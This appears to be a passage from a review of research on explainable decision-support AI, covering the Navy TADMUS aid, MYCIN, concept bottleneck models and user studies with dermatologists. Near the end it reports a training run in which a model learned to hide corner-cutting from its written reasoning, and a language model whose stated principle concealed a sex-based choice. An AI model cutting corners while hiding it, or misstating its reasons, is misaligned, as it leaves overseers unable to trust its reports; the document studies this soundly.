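DSS-2 was still being tested when the 1996 paper appeared. The final TADMUS experiment used a later version of the aid that, like DSS-2, had a built-in map. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002) analyse the results in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure*. (Their description of the aid includes "comparison to norms", so the display had either survived or returned.)

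The experiment involved 96 officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams received the aid and training in decision-making and teamwork, and the other eight received neither. Assignment to the two groups was not random. The main measure was "team decision efficiency", which subtracts workload from performance after converting both to standard scores:

E = (z_performance − z_workload) / √2

Here z_performance is the team's score for handling aircraft correctly, and z_workload is how demanding an individual officer found the work. A positive combined score means performance was high relative to the effort the officer reported.

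In each team that had the aid, only the commanding officer and the tactical action officer used it. Officers in these two roles had an average efficiency of 0.199 with the aid and training, compared with −0.315 without them. For the other four roles, the average was −0.049 with them and 0.081 without. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the aid affected workload and performance only for the people who used it.

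But all six members of a team shared the same performance score, so the contrast between the two users and their teammates can come only from how demanding they found the work. This suggests that the aid made the commanders' work feel easier, which is a real benefit but not evidence of better judgment.

The benefit also appeared mainly in correct actions that teams took late, where average efficiency was 0.138 with the aid and training and −0.180 without them. For actions taken on time, the difference was close to zero. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the teams were deliberating more. If so, this advantage differs from the one Morrison and colleagues reported, which was that teams recognized situations earlier.

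They also mention a separate analysis of the experiment that found better decisions in the teams with the aid and training, but comparing these two groups cannot separate the effect of the aid from that of the training. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, a 1999 account of the plans, that five teams had used the aid without the training in 1998, mainly to refine the procedure. Those teams might have helped separate the two effects, but the efficiency analysis does not include them.

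Navy researchers eventually returned to how the aid assessed threats. Liebhaber and Feher report in *Air Threat Assessment* that earlier work had barely investigated this, and that experienced personnel considered the aid's algorithm for assessing and ranking threats too simple. New studies identified 18 cues that officers use to judge aircraft, although they typically used six to 13 for any one. The most important were the aircraft's origin, identification signal, altitude, distance from commercial air routes and radar signature, along with intelligence reports.

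The studies also found that an officer first forms an idea of what the aircraft is, such as a commercial airliner, and then checks the cues relevant to that type. There was no evidence that officers switched to a different type when the data conflicted with their expectations. They changed their threat ratings, especially if an important cue was wrong, but fitted the conflicting data into their existing idea. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, they offered an explanation for it. This makes the worry about ready-made assumptions more serious, because officers were already inclined to explain conflicts away.

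Liebhaber and Feher recommend a display that shows how much each cue raises or lowers the threat rating. They insist that these be the cues the algorithm uses, as a faithful explanation requires. They describe a new algorithm modelled on how officers assess threats. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers, which is within the range of variation among the officers.

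That test of alignment shows that the algorithm rates aircraft much as officers do, but not that either is right about which aircraft are dangerous. An algorithm that imitates officers this closely may also repeat their mistakes. If it does, an officer who misjudges an airliner would see the aid give the same wrong rating, with familiar cues as its reasons.

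## How does a system produce an explanation in expert cues, and how can that explanation be tested?

The Navy's later threat-rating algorithm could show officers the cues it used because people had chosen those cues and decided how to combine them. A neural network learns from examples instead, so its internal features need not correspond to cues such as "irregular pigment network" unless its developers arrange for that. They can do this in several ways, and in some of them the displayed cues do not affect the answer.

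### Rule traces and reconstructed explanations

The earliest systems to explain their advice worked from rules that people had written. MYCIN, a 1970s system that advised doctors on treating infections, started from a possible conclusion and looked for rules that would establish it, asking the doctor for facts along the way. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid that printed the current rule in English. MYCIN recorded the rules it applied, so a doctor could respond to a question with WHY to see the rules that had led to it, or ask HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion.

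A trace like this is faithful almost by definition, because it records the computation, but it can still be a poor explanation. Programmers had added rules for bookkeeping and efficiency, and these appeared in traces alongside the medical ones. The medical rules also lacked their justifications. One ruled out tetracycline for children under seven without mentioning that the drug discolours their teeth, so a doctor treating a child with a dangerous infection could see that MYCIN had applied the rule, but not why the rule existed.

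The XPLAIN system kept its explanations tied to its computation. It generated its advice program from a model of the medical domain and recorded which facts had led to which parts of the program. It could then justify its advice with the knowledge it had used to build the program.

Wick and Thompson (1989) argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning and add knowledge about the domain, which makes explaining a separate problem to solve. They point out in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992) that traces of a system's reasoning suit the engineers who maintain it better than the people who use it. They produced their *reconstructive explanations* through a process largely separate from the original reasoning. Some later tools went further, such as the one Kühn and Birk describe in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*,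 which does not rely on the record of how the system arrived at its plan.

People often explain things this way. A doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and then take a student through the textbook signs, which teaches the student more than "I've seen it before" would. The danger is that a reconstruction can support a conclusion with better reasons than the system used. If MYCIN had reached a diagnosis through a faulty rule, a trace would have included that rule, but a reconstruction might have replaced it with a sound argument for the same diagnosis. Southwick warns that some explanations make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it.

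### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts from the input and then computes its answer from those concepts. The idea is older than modern neural networks, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn almost any such network into one. The developer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept and trains each unit to match labels that people have given. The model is then

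ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the input, the *encoder* g turns it into concept values, and the *predictor* f turns those values into the answer ŷ. In one of Koh and colleagues' tests, x was a knee X-ray, g predicted ten findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f used them to grade the severity of arthritis.

The predictor can be very simple. Suppose a melanoma model has three concepts: an irregular pigment network, a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish area over part of the mole) and symmetry. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the model adds them up with these invented weights:

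score = −1 + 2 × (irregular network) + 1.5 × (blue-white veil) − 1.8 × (symmetry)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), converts the score into a probability, and the model outputs "melanoma" if the probability is above 0.5.

| Concepts present | Score | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0.27 |
| Irregular network | 1 | 0.73 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Irregular network and blue-white veil | 2.5 | 0.92 |
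| Irregular network and symmetry | −0.8 | 0.31 |

If the model detects only an irregular network, it outputs "melanoma" with a probability of 0.73. A dermatologist who looks at the mole and finds a regular network can set that cue to 0, which lowers the probability to 0.27 and changes the verdict. This *concept intervention* lets an overseer correct one cue and immediately see the effect.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In *independent* training, the developer trains g to predict people's concept labels and f to predict the answer from those same labels, so f never sees g's mistakes until the model is in use. In *sequential* training, the developer trains g first and then trains f on the values g produces. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

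L = L_task + λ L_concepts

where L_task measures errors in the answer, L_concepts measures errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is small, the model can improve its score by making its concept values slightly less accurate and more useful for the answer.

On the X-rays, all three versions did about as well as an ordinary neural network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the independent and sequential versions misidentified about 24% of the birds, the joint version 19.9% and an ordinary network 17.5%. Koh and colleagues note that the joint version could modify the concepts to improve its answers. That helps accuracy, but a unit labelled "irregular network" may come to represent something else as well.

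### Concept values that carry more than their names

Most bottleneck models use *soft* concept values, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the melanoma model gives an irregular network a value of 0.95 for one mole and 0.55 for another. For both moles, the veil is 0 and symmetry is 0.3. A screen that lists every concept above 0.5 would show the same explanation, "irregular network", for both. But the probability of melanoma is 0.59 for the first mole and 0.39 for the second, so the model classifies the first as melanoma and the second as harmless.

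The values may differ because the pigment network is fainter in the second mole. But the encoder may also have learned to raise the network value whenever a ruler appears in the photograph, because that improved its diagnoses during training. The ruler would then be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on the real question. Researchers call it *leakage* when concept values carry information that their names do not express.

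Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where c is the true value of the concept, ĉ is the model's value and y is the correct answer. In other words, the model's value for "irregular network" reveals more about whether the mole is melanoma than the actual presence of an irregular network would. A concept can leak information about other concepts in the same way.

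They demonstrate this with a two-concept task where the answer is "yes" if either concept is present. When they trained a joint model with a λ of 0.01, its value for the first concept strongly predicted both the second concept and the answer. The values were distributed more like the answer than like the concept they were supposed to represent.

Leakage can make corrections dangerous. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model has learned to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly erase that information.

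*Hard* concepts prevent this. The developer trains the two parts independently and rounds every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor, so the values can't carry hidden information. A ruler could still raise the network value from 0.4 to 0.6, and the model would then report an irregular network that isn't there. Nobody can see why a value is 0.95 rather than 0.55, but a dermatologist can spot a falsely reported network by looking at the mole.

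### The dispute over leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, regard leakage as a basic design flaw. The usual training requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other things. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the whole image and still meet the requirement. They propose adding a penalty whenever a unit's value can't be predicted from the label of its concept. Two moles that both have an irregular network should then get about the same value, whether or not there is a ruler in the image.

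Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that real lists of concepts are almost never complete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. In one test, models had to identify bird species with only 22 named concepts. A model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while one with 500 additional unlabelled units was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the named concepts almost as well.

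Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* under two conditions. The additional units must contain the relevant information that the named concepts lack (*sufficiency*), and the information about each named concept must stay in the unit that a user would edit (*localisation*). Developers can encourage both by also training the model to give the right answer when every named concept has its true value. The leaky bird model, which had this training, also seemed to use the named concepts normally. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the model without leakage, compared with 4.5 between two non-leaky models with different random starting points.

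This is a good argument that leaky models make better classifiers, but a weaker one that their explanations are adequate. The five largest weights don't show how much the 500 unlabelled units contribute together, and much of the additional accuracy presumably comes from them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but argues that the same is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. That seems to confuse an incomplete description of the bird with an incomplete account of what the predictor used. With hard concepts and no leakage, the list may not fully describe the bird, but it includes everything the predictor used, whereas with 500 unlabelled units it is incomplete in both respects.

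Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledged that localisation and sufficiency don't guarantee useful corrections, because the predictor also has to use the concepts properly. Espinosa Zarlenga then joined some critics of leakage in studying what happens when people correct such models. Their paper, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), proves that when the predictor doesn't use the concepts properly, correcting one can make its predictions arbitrarily worse, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly.

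Their main concern is partial correction, since nobody will check hundreds of concepts for every case. The melanoma example shows how partial correction can do harm even without leakage. Suppose a melanoma has a blue-white veil and no irregular network, but the model misses the veil and wrongly detects a network. The two errors offset each other, and the model outputs "melanoma" with a probability of 0.73. A dermatologist who corrects only the network lowers the probability to 0.27 and gets the wrong diagnosis. Correcting the veil as well raises it to 0.62.

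Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. The models that had learned to answer well with every concept corrected performed slightly better on average after all the corrections than before them. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss at some point during the corrections was higher than it had been at the start. When the researchers also penalised the models during training for getting worse after a correction, this figure fell to 51.4%.

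The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) counts an order as harmful if the loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point. The worst rise is more informative, and the new penalty reduced its average from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Harm was also more common when the named concepts explained less of the task, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most necessary.

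### Separate outputs for the diagnosis and the reasons

A classifier can also produce its diagnosis and its reasons together. The 2024 melanoma system based its diagnosis on the features it detected, so its reasons were part of the calculation. Its developers could train it only on images whose features dermatologists had annotated, which limited its accuracy on new images.

For their 2025 study, Chanda and colleagues gave the classifier two output layers, or *heads*, one for the diagnosis and one for the characteristics, so that they could train the diagnosis head on every image and the characteristics head only on the annotated ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for melanomas and harmless moles, was 86.5% on held-out test images, compared with 81% for the 2024 system. On images from a separate clinic, it was 76.9%, about the same as an ordinary classifier without explanations.

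The drawback of this design is that the diagnosis is no longer computed from the named characteristics. A bottleneck model predicts the characteristics from the image and then the diagnosis from those characteristics, whereas a model with two heads predicts both directly from the image. Koh and colleagues had pointed out in 2020 that editing a concept in a model like this does not change its answer. A dermatologist could tell the system that there is no irregular network, and it would still output "melanoma" with the same confidence.

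The two heads share the layers below them, so the same visual features may well influence both, but they don't have to. The diagnosis head could respond to a ruler while the characteristics head correctly detects an irregular network, which would make the explanation aligned but unfaithful.

Chanda and colleagues also showed only the explanation in which the system was most confident, whereas their earlier study had shown all of them. They suggest that this made the display less confusing and the explanation more likely to be correct. But the system's confidence that a feature is present doesn't measure how much that feature affected the diagnosis. The system could show an obvious pigment network as its explanation even if the diagnosis would have been the same without it.

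A list like this may still help, because it draws attention to real features of the mole. In that respect it is more like a second opinion about the image than an explanation of the system's decision.

### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can generate explanations in the vocabulary of almost any field without anyone labeling concepts first. Given a description of a patient, a model can output that heart disease is likely and cite the type of chest pain and the result of an exercise test. This makes using a language model the easiest of these methods to apply to a new field.

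This method also offers the fewest guarantees that the stated reasons led to the answer. The model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, and nothing in its construction forces the answer to follow from them. Reasons written after the answer can't have caused it. When the model writes its reasons first, they may influence the answer, but so may something in the patient's description that the model never mentions.

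Researchers have often tested explanations by adding a hint to the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this test becomes less useful as models improve, because hints rarely change newer models' answers. If a hint doesn't change the answer, the explanation can be accurate without mentioning it, and researchers can't learn from the test how the model explains its other decisions.

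### Tests that change a cue or the input

A more general approach is to change one of the stated reasons and see whether the output changes. Concept intervention does this inside the model. For a bottleneck model, it shows how much the answer depends on each concept value, while for a two-headed classifier, it shows that the answer doesn't depend on the displayed values.

But intervention tests only the predictor, not the encoder. Setting "irregular network" to 0 shows that the diagnosis depends on the number with that label, but not that the number depends on the network in the mole. Checking the model's concept accuracy helps, but as Koh and colleagues note, a model that has learned a misleading correlation can still score well if the test images contain the same correlation. For example, if most of the moles with irregular networks have rulers beside them in both the training and test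 images, a model that detects rulers will appear to detect irregular networks accurately.

The size of a model's response to corrections can also mislead. Lai and colleagues studied models that diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound images using six findings, such as the shape and margin of a lump. They compared two training methods, one designed to reduce the average loss after corrections and the other to reduce the worst loss. In all 21 comparisons, the second method made corrections less harmful but reduced their helpfulness by more. A model whose output never changed after a correction would have no harmful corrections, so a low rate of harmful corrections is not enough to show that a model uses the findings well.

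In the same paper, the models' diagnoses on one of the three sets of images were better than the reasons given for them. The models identified each of the six findings less accurately than if they had always given the most common value. Yet they ranked a random malignant case above a random benign one about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The diagnoses presumably depended on something in the images that the named findings did not convey.

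*Deletion* tests remove a cue and check whether the conclusion stays the same. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar et al., 2026) uses deletion to shorten explanations. Its system collects cues one at a time until it can make a diagnosis, then drops any cue that isn't needed for that diagnosis.

Deletion can underestimate the effect of cues that overlap. If a mole has both an irregular network and a blue-white veil, the melanoma model gives a probability of 0.92. Deleting the veil lowers this to 0.73 and deleting the network lowers it to 0.62, but the verdict is "melanoma" either way. Deleting both lowers it to 0.27. A tester who deletes one cue at a time and looks only at the verdict would wrongly conclude that neither cue mattered. Testers therefore need to track the probability and delete cues in combination.

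A reason can pass these tests and still be false. If a bottleneck model wrongly detects an irregular network and diagnoses melanoma because of it, its explanation is faithful but based on a false observation. Across five sets of medical images, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues found that 27.1% of the correct diagnoses from the best earlier method of this kind relied on at least one cue that the system had got wrong. Their own method reduced this to 9.6%.

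An overseer can spot a false cue by looking at the image, but the diagnosis may still be correct. Rejecting every diagnosis with a false cue would have discarded more than a quarter of the earlier method's correct ones. In a model with a bottleneck, it is better to correct the cue and see whether the diagnosis changes, although the missed veil example shows that this can also go wrong.

*Counterfactual edits* change the input instead. A tester could erase the ruler from a photograph and run the whole system again. If the value for "irregular network" drops, the encoder was using the ruler. If only the diagnosis changes, the ruler influenced it in some other way. Unlike concept intervention, this works for every kind of system, including one whose internal values the tester can't access.

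The hard part is producing a realistic case that differs only in the intended way. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests of language models that inserted random words or generated edits automatically. When they tried one such method on descriptions of breast cancer patients, some of the edited descriptions were medically inconsistent. A system's odd answer about an impossible patient is weak evidence of how it treats real ones. They also object to changing only one thing at a time, because that misses the combined effect of two features.

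### Predicting the system from its explanation

An explanation that correctly describes how a system decides should help people predict what the system will decide in other cases. Researchers call this property *simulatability*. If an explanation attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, an observer should expect a different diagnosis for a much younger but otherwise similar patient.

Mayne and colleagues used this idea to test 18 language models on seven datasets, including records of heart disease, diabetes and income. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about one case and explained its answer. Five other language models acted as observers and predicted how the first model would answer the same question about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from the same data and differed from the originals in no more than two features, so they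 were realistic. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

Normalised gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A is the observers' accuracy with or without the explanation. For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information about its behaviour.

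It is less clear how much of this reflects knowledge of the model's own reasoning. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These substitutes achieved gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. Most of the benefit was therefore available from another model with access only to the question and the answer, much like a reconstructive explanation. Perhaps language models tend to use similar criteria. The models' own explanations still had a consistent advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is the paper's best evidence that they contain more than a plausible guess.

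Some explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 7% of cases for the most capable models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in about 15% for the smallest. It is hard to say what the figure would be today, because newer models have replaced those in the study and there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

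In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to stay on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle required staying on course both times, and nothing in the explanation indicated that the sex of the victims mattered.

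Few of the failures looked like attempts to hide a bias. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed than when sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to put complicated criteria into words. Some explanations also failed because the model would have answered the same question differently on another attempt, which no explanation could have predicted.

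These results are averages over short questions with two possible answers, and all the observers were language models. A dermatologist might find the same explanation more useful or less useful than they did. The models also had no obvious incentive to misstate their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open what happens when models have one.

Training can create such an incentive by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for cutting corners to the model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed cutting corners 61% less often, but this didn't show that it was doing so less, because the share of corner-cutting it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought its behaviour had improved. Google gives this as an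 example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

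## Do explanations in expert cues help people catch an AI's errors?

Few researchers have tested whether explanations in expert cues help people catch an AI's errors. According to *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, only three of 93 papers from 2023 on diagnosing melanoma with AI compared dermatologists' performance with and without the AI. An experiment that answers the question also has to compare advice with and without named cues, and analyze the cases where the advice was wrong separately.

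The best evidence comes from four experiments, two with members of the public and two with dermatologists. In one, people who saw named cues caught more of the system's errors. In the other three, the cues did little or nothing to help people catch errors, and any benefit came mostly from cases where the system was right.

### Sorting emails

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people in Britain, recruited online. About half sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, and the rest sorted photographs of birds into two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items. A concept bottleneck model gave the advice, and the researchers chose the items so that it was right about eight and wrong about two. They warned participants that the system could make mistakes, but never told them whether an answer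 was correct.

There were four groups, which differed in the help they got:

- **No AI:** only the email or photograph.
- **Verdict only:** the model's answer, without reasons.
- **Fixed cues:** the answer and six boxes, one for each cue, coloured blue if the model had detected the cue and grey if it had not.
- **Changeable cues:** the same boxes, which people could click to switch a cue on or off and see whether the answer changed.

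For the emails, three cues pointed to fraud: a warning about a problem, time pressure and a request to open an attachment. The other three pointed to a legitimate message: news about an existing service, a procedural tone and a request for a reply.

People without AI sorted 76% of the emails correctly, compared with 81% for people who saw only the model's verdict and 83% for each of the groups that saw cues. The three groups with AI did not differ significantly overall, but they did when the model was wrong. On those emails, the verdict-only group was right about 55% of the time and the group that saw fixed cues about 68%, so overreliance fell from 45% to 32%. Both groups were right about roughly 87% of the emails that the model had classified correctly, so underreliance hardly changed and the cues had not simply made people more suspicious of everything.

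This is the clearest evidence that named cues can help people catch errors, but people with no AI did about as well on these emails as people with fixed cues. The cues seem to have protected people from a misleading verdict without helping them notice more than they would have alone. That protection would still be useful wherever people will see the verdict anyway.

The group with changeable cues saw the same boxes, so it should have had the same advantage, but its advantage over the verdict-only group was a little over half as large and not statistically significant. The model also got only six emails in the pool wrong. The statistical analysis allowed for some emails being harder than others, but not for cues helping more with some emails, so one or two unusual emails could account for much of the effect.

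A bigger doubt is that the instructions may have helped people more than the explanations did. Before they started, both groups that saw cues read a list defining each cue and the answer it pointed to. The other two groups did not. Someone who has just learned that time pressure suggests fraud can apply that to every email, whatever the boxes show. A fifth group that read the list but saw only verdicts would have separated the two effects.

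An earlier experiment suggests that people learn from named concepts in this way. As Bogani and colleagues describe it, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) had people play two games unaided, then with help, then unaided again. Explanations in named concepts led to more improvement between the first and last rounds. Each group had only 15 people. The researchers measured performance when nobody was receiving advice, so the result concerns training rather than error detection.

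The email cues were not quite expert cues either. They came from an existing collection of emails that language models had labelled, and Bogani and colleagues renamed them to make them easier to understand. The researchers also removed the senders' addresses, because a suspicious address is a strong sign of fraud and was not among the model's six cues. This made the experiment cleaner, but it also took away a cue that an expert would probably check early on and that participants could have found by looking beyond the list.

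### Identifying birds

The bird task was less familiar, but its cues were easier to check. They included a striped chest, a white throat and plain sides. The researchers used only photographs that showed the relevant parts of the bird. When two researchers independently checked the cues in each item, they agreed 90% of the time for the birds and 74% for the emails.

The table shows how often people identified the birds correctly. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's averages, not reported in it, and could be off by around five percentage points.

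| Help from the AI | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
| Verdict only | 85% | about 55% |
| Fixed cues | 90% | about 50% |
| Changeable cues | 89% | 60% |

Overall, both groups with cues did significantly better than people without AI, while the verdict-only group did not. But the benefit came entirely from birds that the model identified correctly. On birds it misidentified, every group with AI did worse than the group without it, although none of these differences was statistically significant. People shown fixed cues did no better on these birds than people shown only the verdict.

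The group without AI is an imperfect baseline. The researchers excluded 38% of participants in the bird task, mostly for failing attention checks, and about two-thirds of those failures were in this group. The people who remained in it may have been unusually careful.

Fixed cues did not help people with the birds the model misidentified, which is surprising because these errors should have been easy to spot. When the researchers gave the model the correct cues for 59 test photographs, it identified every bird, so its mistakes must have started with cues it had detected wrongly or too weakly. If its explanation had listed a striped chest for a plain-chested bird, anyone could have seen the mistake.

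One possible reason is that false cues were common even when the verdict was right. According to the labels in the bird dataset, about 40% of the cues the model reported in the test photographs were not there. Someone who noticed a false cue could not tell whether it had changed the answer.

In an exploratory analysis, Bogani and colleagues looked at birds that the model had identified correctly despite getting up to two cues wrong. People with fixed cues tended to become less likely to accept the correct answer as the number of wrong cues rose, while people with changeable cues did not. The trend in each group could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Wrong cues may therefore make people rely too little on the model when they can't test whether those cues matter.

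Some of the cues also had misleading names. The researchers trained one part of the model to detect a brown crown and another to detect a yellowish nape, but showed these cues to participants as "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow". A participant who saw no crest might have rejected the cue even though the model had correctly detected a brown crown. The bird experiment is therefore a weaker test of accurate explanations than it appears.

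### Letting people change the cues

The people who could change cues changed 33% of the bird cues that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. People can evidently spot wrong cues, though they left most of them alone. About a third of the participants never clicked on a cue in either task. The rest changed about half of the wrong bird cues.

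Changing cues was associated with more accurate answers for birds but not for emails. People were right about 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one cue and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues think the results differed because the email cues were more subjective and people felt surer of their own judgment.

Their supplement suggests another reason. Correcting every cue would have made the bird model perfect on the test photographs, but would have raised the email model's accuracy only from 92.3% to about 93%. Most of the email model's wrong verdicts would have remained because the six cues did not contain enough information, and changing cues can reveal only errors that come from incorrect cues.

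Excluding people who never clicked, the group with changeable cues was right about 86% of the birds, compared with 79% for the verdict-only group, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Bogani and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to greater resistance to the model's errors, because excluding the non-clickers raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on birds the model got wrong. But the model got four times as many birds right as wrong, so the smaller rise on those it got right, from 89% to 91%, contributed more to the average. The people who clicked did significantly better than the verdict-only group only on birds the model had identified correctly.

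This comparison also removes the least engaged people from one group but not the other. Bogani and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the difference, but doubt it explains all of it, because leaving out the non-clickers did not produce a similar gain for emails. This is only weak reassurance, because far more people failed attention checks in the bird task, so engagement may have mattered more there.

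The link between clicking and accuracy also held among only the people who clicked, in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and between birds, so it is hard to explain by motivation alone. But people may have clicked mostly when they already recognized the bird and could see what the model had got wrong.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had already tested cues that people could change, using a version of blackjack. According to Bogani and colleagues, changing the cues seemed to help most when the model was relatively inaccurate. But each group had only 13 people, no group worked without AI, and participants had to use sliders for cues that were simply true or false, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth ten.

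Furby and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people with expertise in dermatology did a realistic image task. This combination matters most for expert-cue explanations, since these participants could check the cues and change them. But the experiment had no group without AI, no group that saw only the verdict and no group with fixed cues, so it could not show whether the advice, the cues or the ability to change them was responsible for the participants' results.

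### Dermatologists and named features

The two melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues tested experts in their own field. In the first, published in 2024, 116 clinicians each diagnosed 15 images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. They worked without the AI in round one, saw its diagnosis in round two, and saw its diagnosis with named and outlined features in round three.

Chanda and colleagues report that when the diagnosis was wrong, the clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without features and 67.9% of the time with them. Overreliance therefore rose by about five percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). The features may have made no difference, or they may have made the clinicians noticeably more likely to accept errors, but a large improvement is very unlikely.

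The study's supplement shows more clearly what this would mean for patients. With features, the clinicians recognised more melanomas (67.9%, up from 63.9%) but also mistook more harmless moles for melanoma. They could also choose to remove a mole they thought was harmless, as doctors often do to be safe. Counting these removals, Chanda and colleagues found that the clinicians would have removed 74.5% of the melanomas when working alone, 90.3% with the system's diagnosis, and 90.5% when they also saw features, so almost all of the benefit came from the diagnosis. The share of harmless moles they would have removed rose from 51% to 54% when the features were added.

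The features did increase trust. The paper reports an average increase of 17.5%, apparently calculated by averaging the percentage change for each image, but mean trust rose only from 6.72 to 6.96 on the ten-point scale. Confidence rose from 7.52 to 7.78.

Trust also depended slightly on whether the system's reasons matched the clinician's own. In the first round, the clinicians chose features from the same list to explain their diagnoses. When a clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, trust tended to be higher if they had named the same features (a correlation of 0.23). When both diagnosed a harmless mole, the correlation was slightly negative. The system often explained these diagnoses with "melanoma simulator", which means a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma and is closer to a conclusion than a cue. Many clinicians disagreed with this explanation.

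Chanda and colleagues describe the system's reasons as strongly aligned with the clinicians' reasons. They measured overlap on a scale from 0, for no features in common, to 1, for identical lists. The average overlap was 0.27 between the system and a clinician and only 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image, so by this measure the system's reasons resembled the clinicians' about as much as the clinicians' resembled each other's.

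That makes it harder for experts to catch errors by checking the features. Dermatologists who disagree with a listed feature can't conclude that the system is wrong, because a colleague might well disagree with them too.

### The 2025 study

In the second study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the system's diagnosis and then with one named feature as well. The study used the two-headed classifier, which does not calculate its diagnosis from the displayed feature. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which comes to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

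In both studies, everyone saw the features last, on images that they had already diagnosed. The dermatologists could therefore have benefited from practice with the task or experience with the system, even if doctors remember medical images poorly, as Chanda and colleagues argue from research in radiology. Showing the features first to half of the participants would have controlled for this.

The paper reports little about what happened when the system was wrong. It mentions no significant difference between the two rounds in these cases, but that result appears in a passage about eye movements and probably refers to how often the dermatologists' eyes stopped at a point on the screen.

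The published figures allow a rough answer for the 25 dermatologists who wore a dedicated eye tracker. They made 400 diagnoses in each round. When they saw features, their correct diagnoses rose from 336 to 345, while their disagreements with the system fell from 58 to 45. Overruling wrong advice adds a correct diagnosis and overruling right advice removes one, so these changes imply that the dermatologists rejected right advice 11 fewer times and caught two fewer errors.

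This calculation assumes that the system gave the same diagnoses in both rounds. Some of the paper's case counts also conflict with each other, and the improvement in this smaller group was not statistically significant. Within these limits, the figures suggest that the features helped because the dermatologists accepted more good advice, not because they caught more bad advice.

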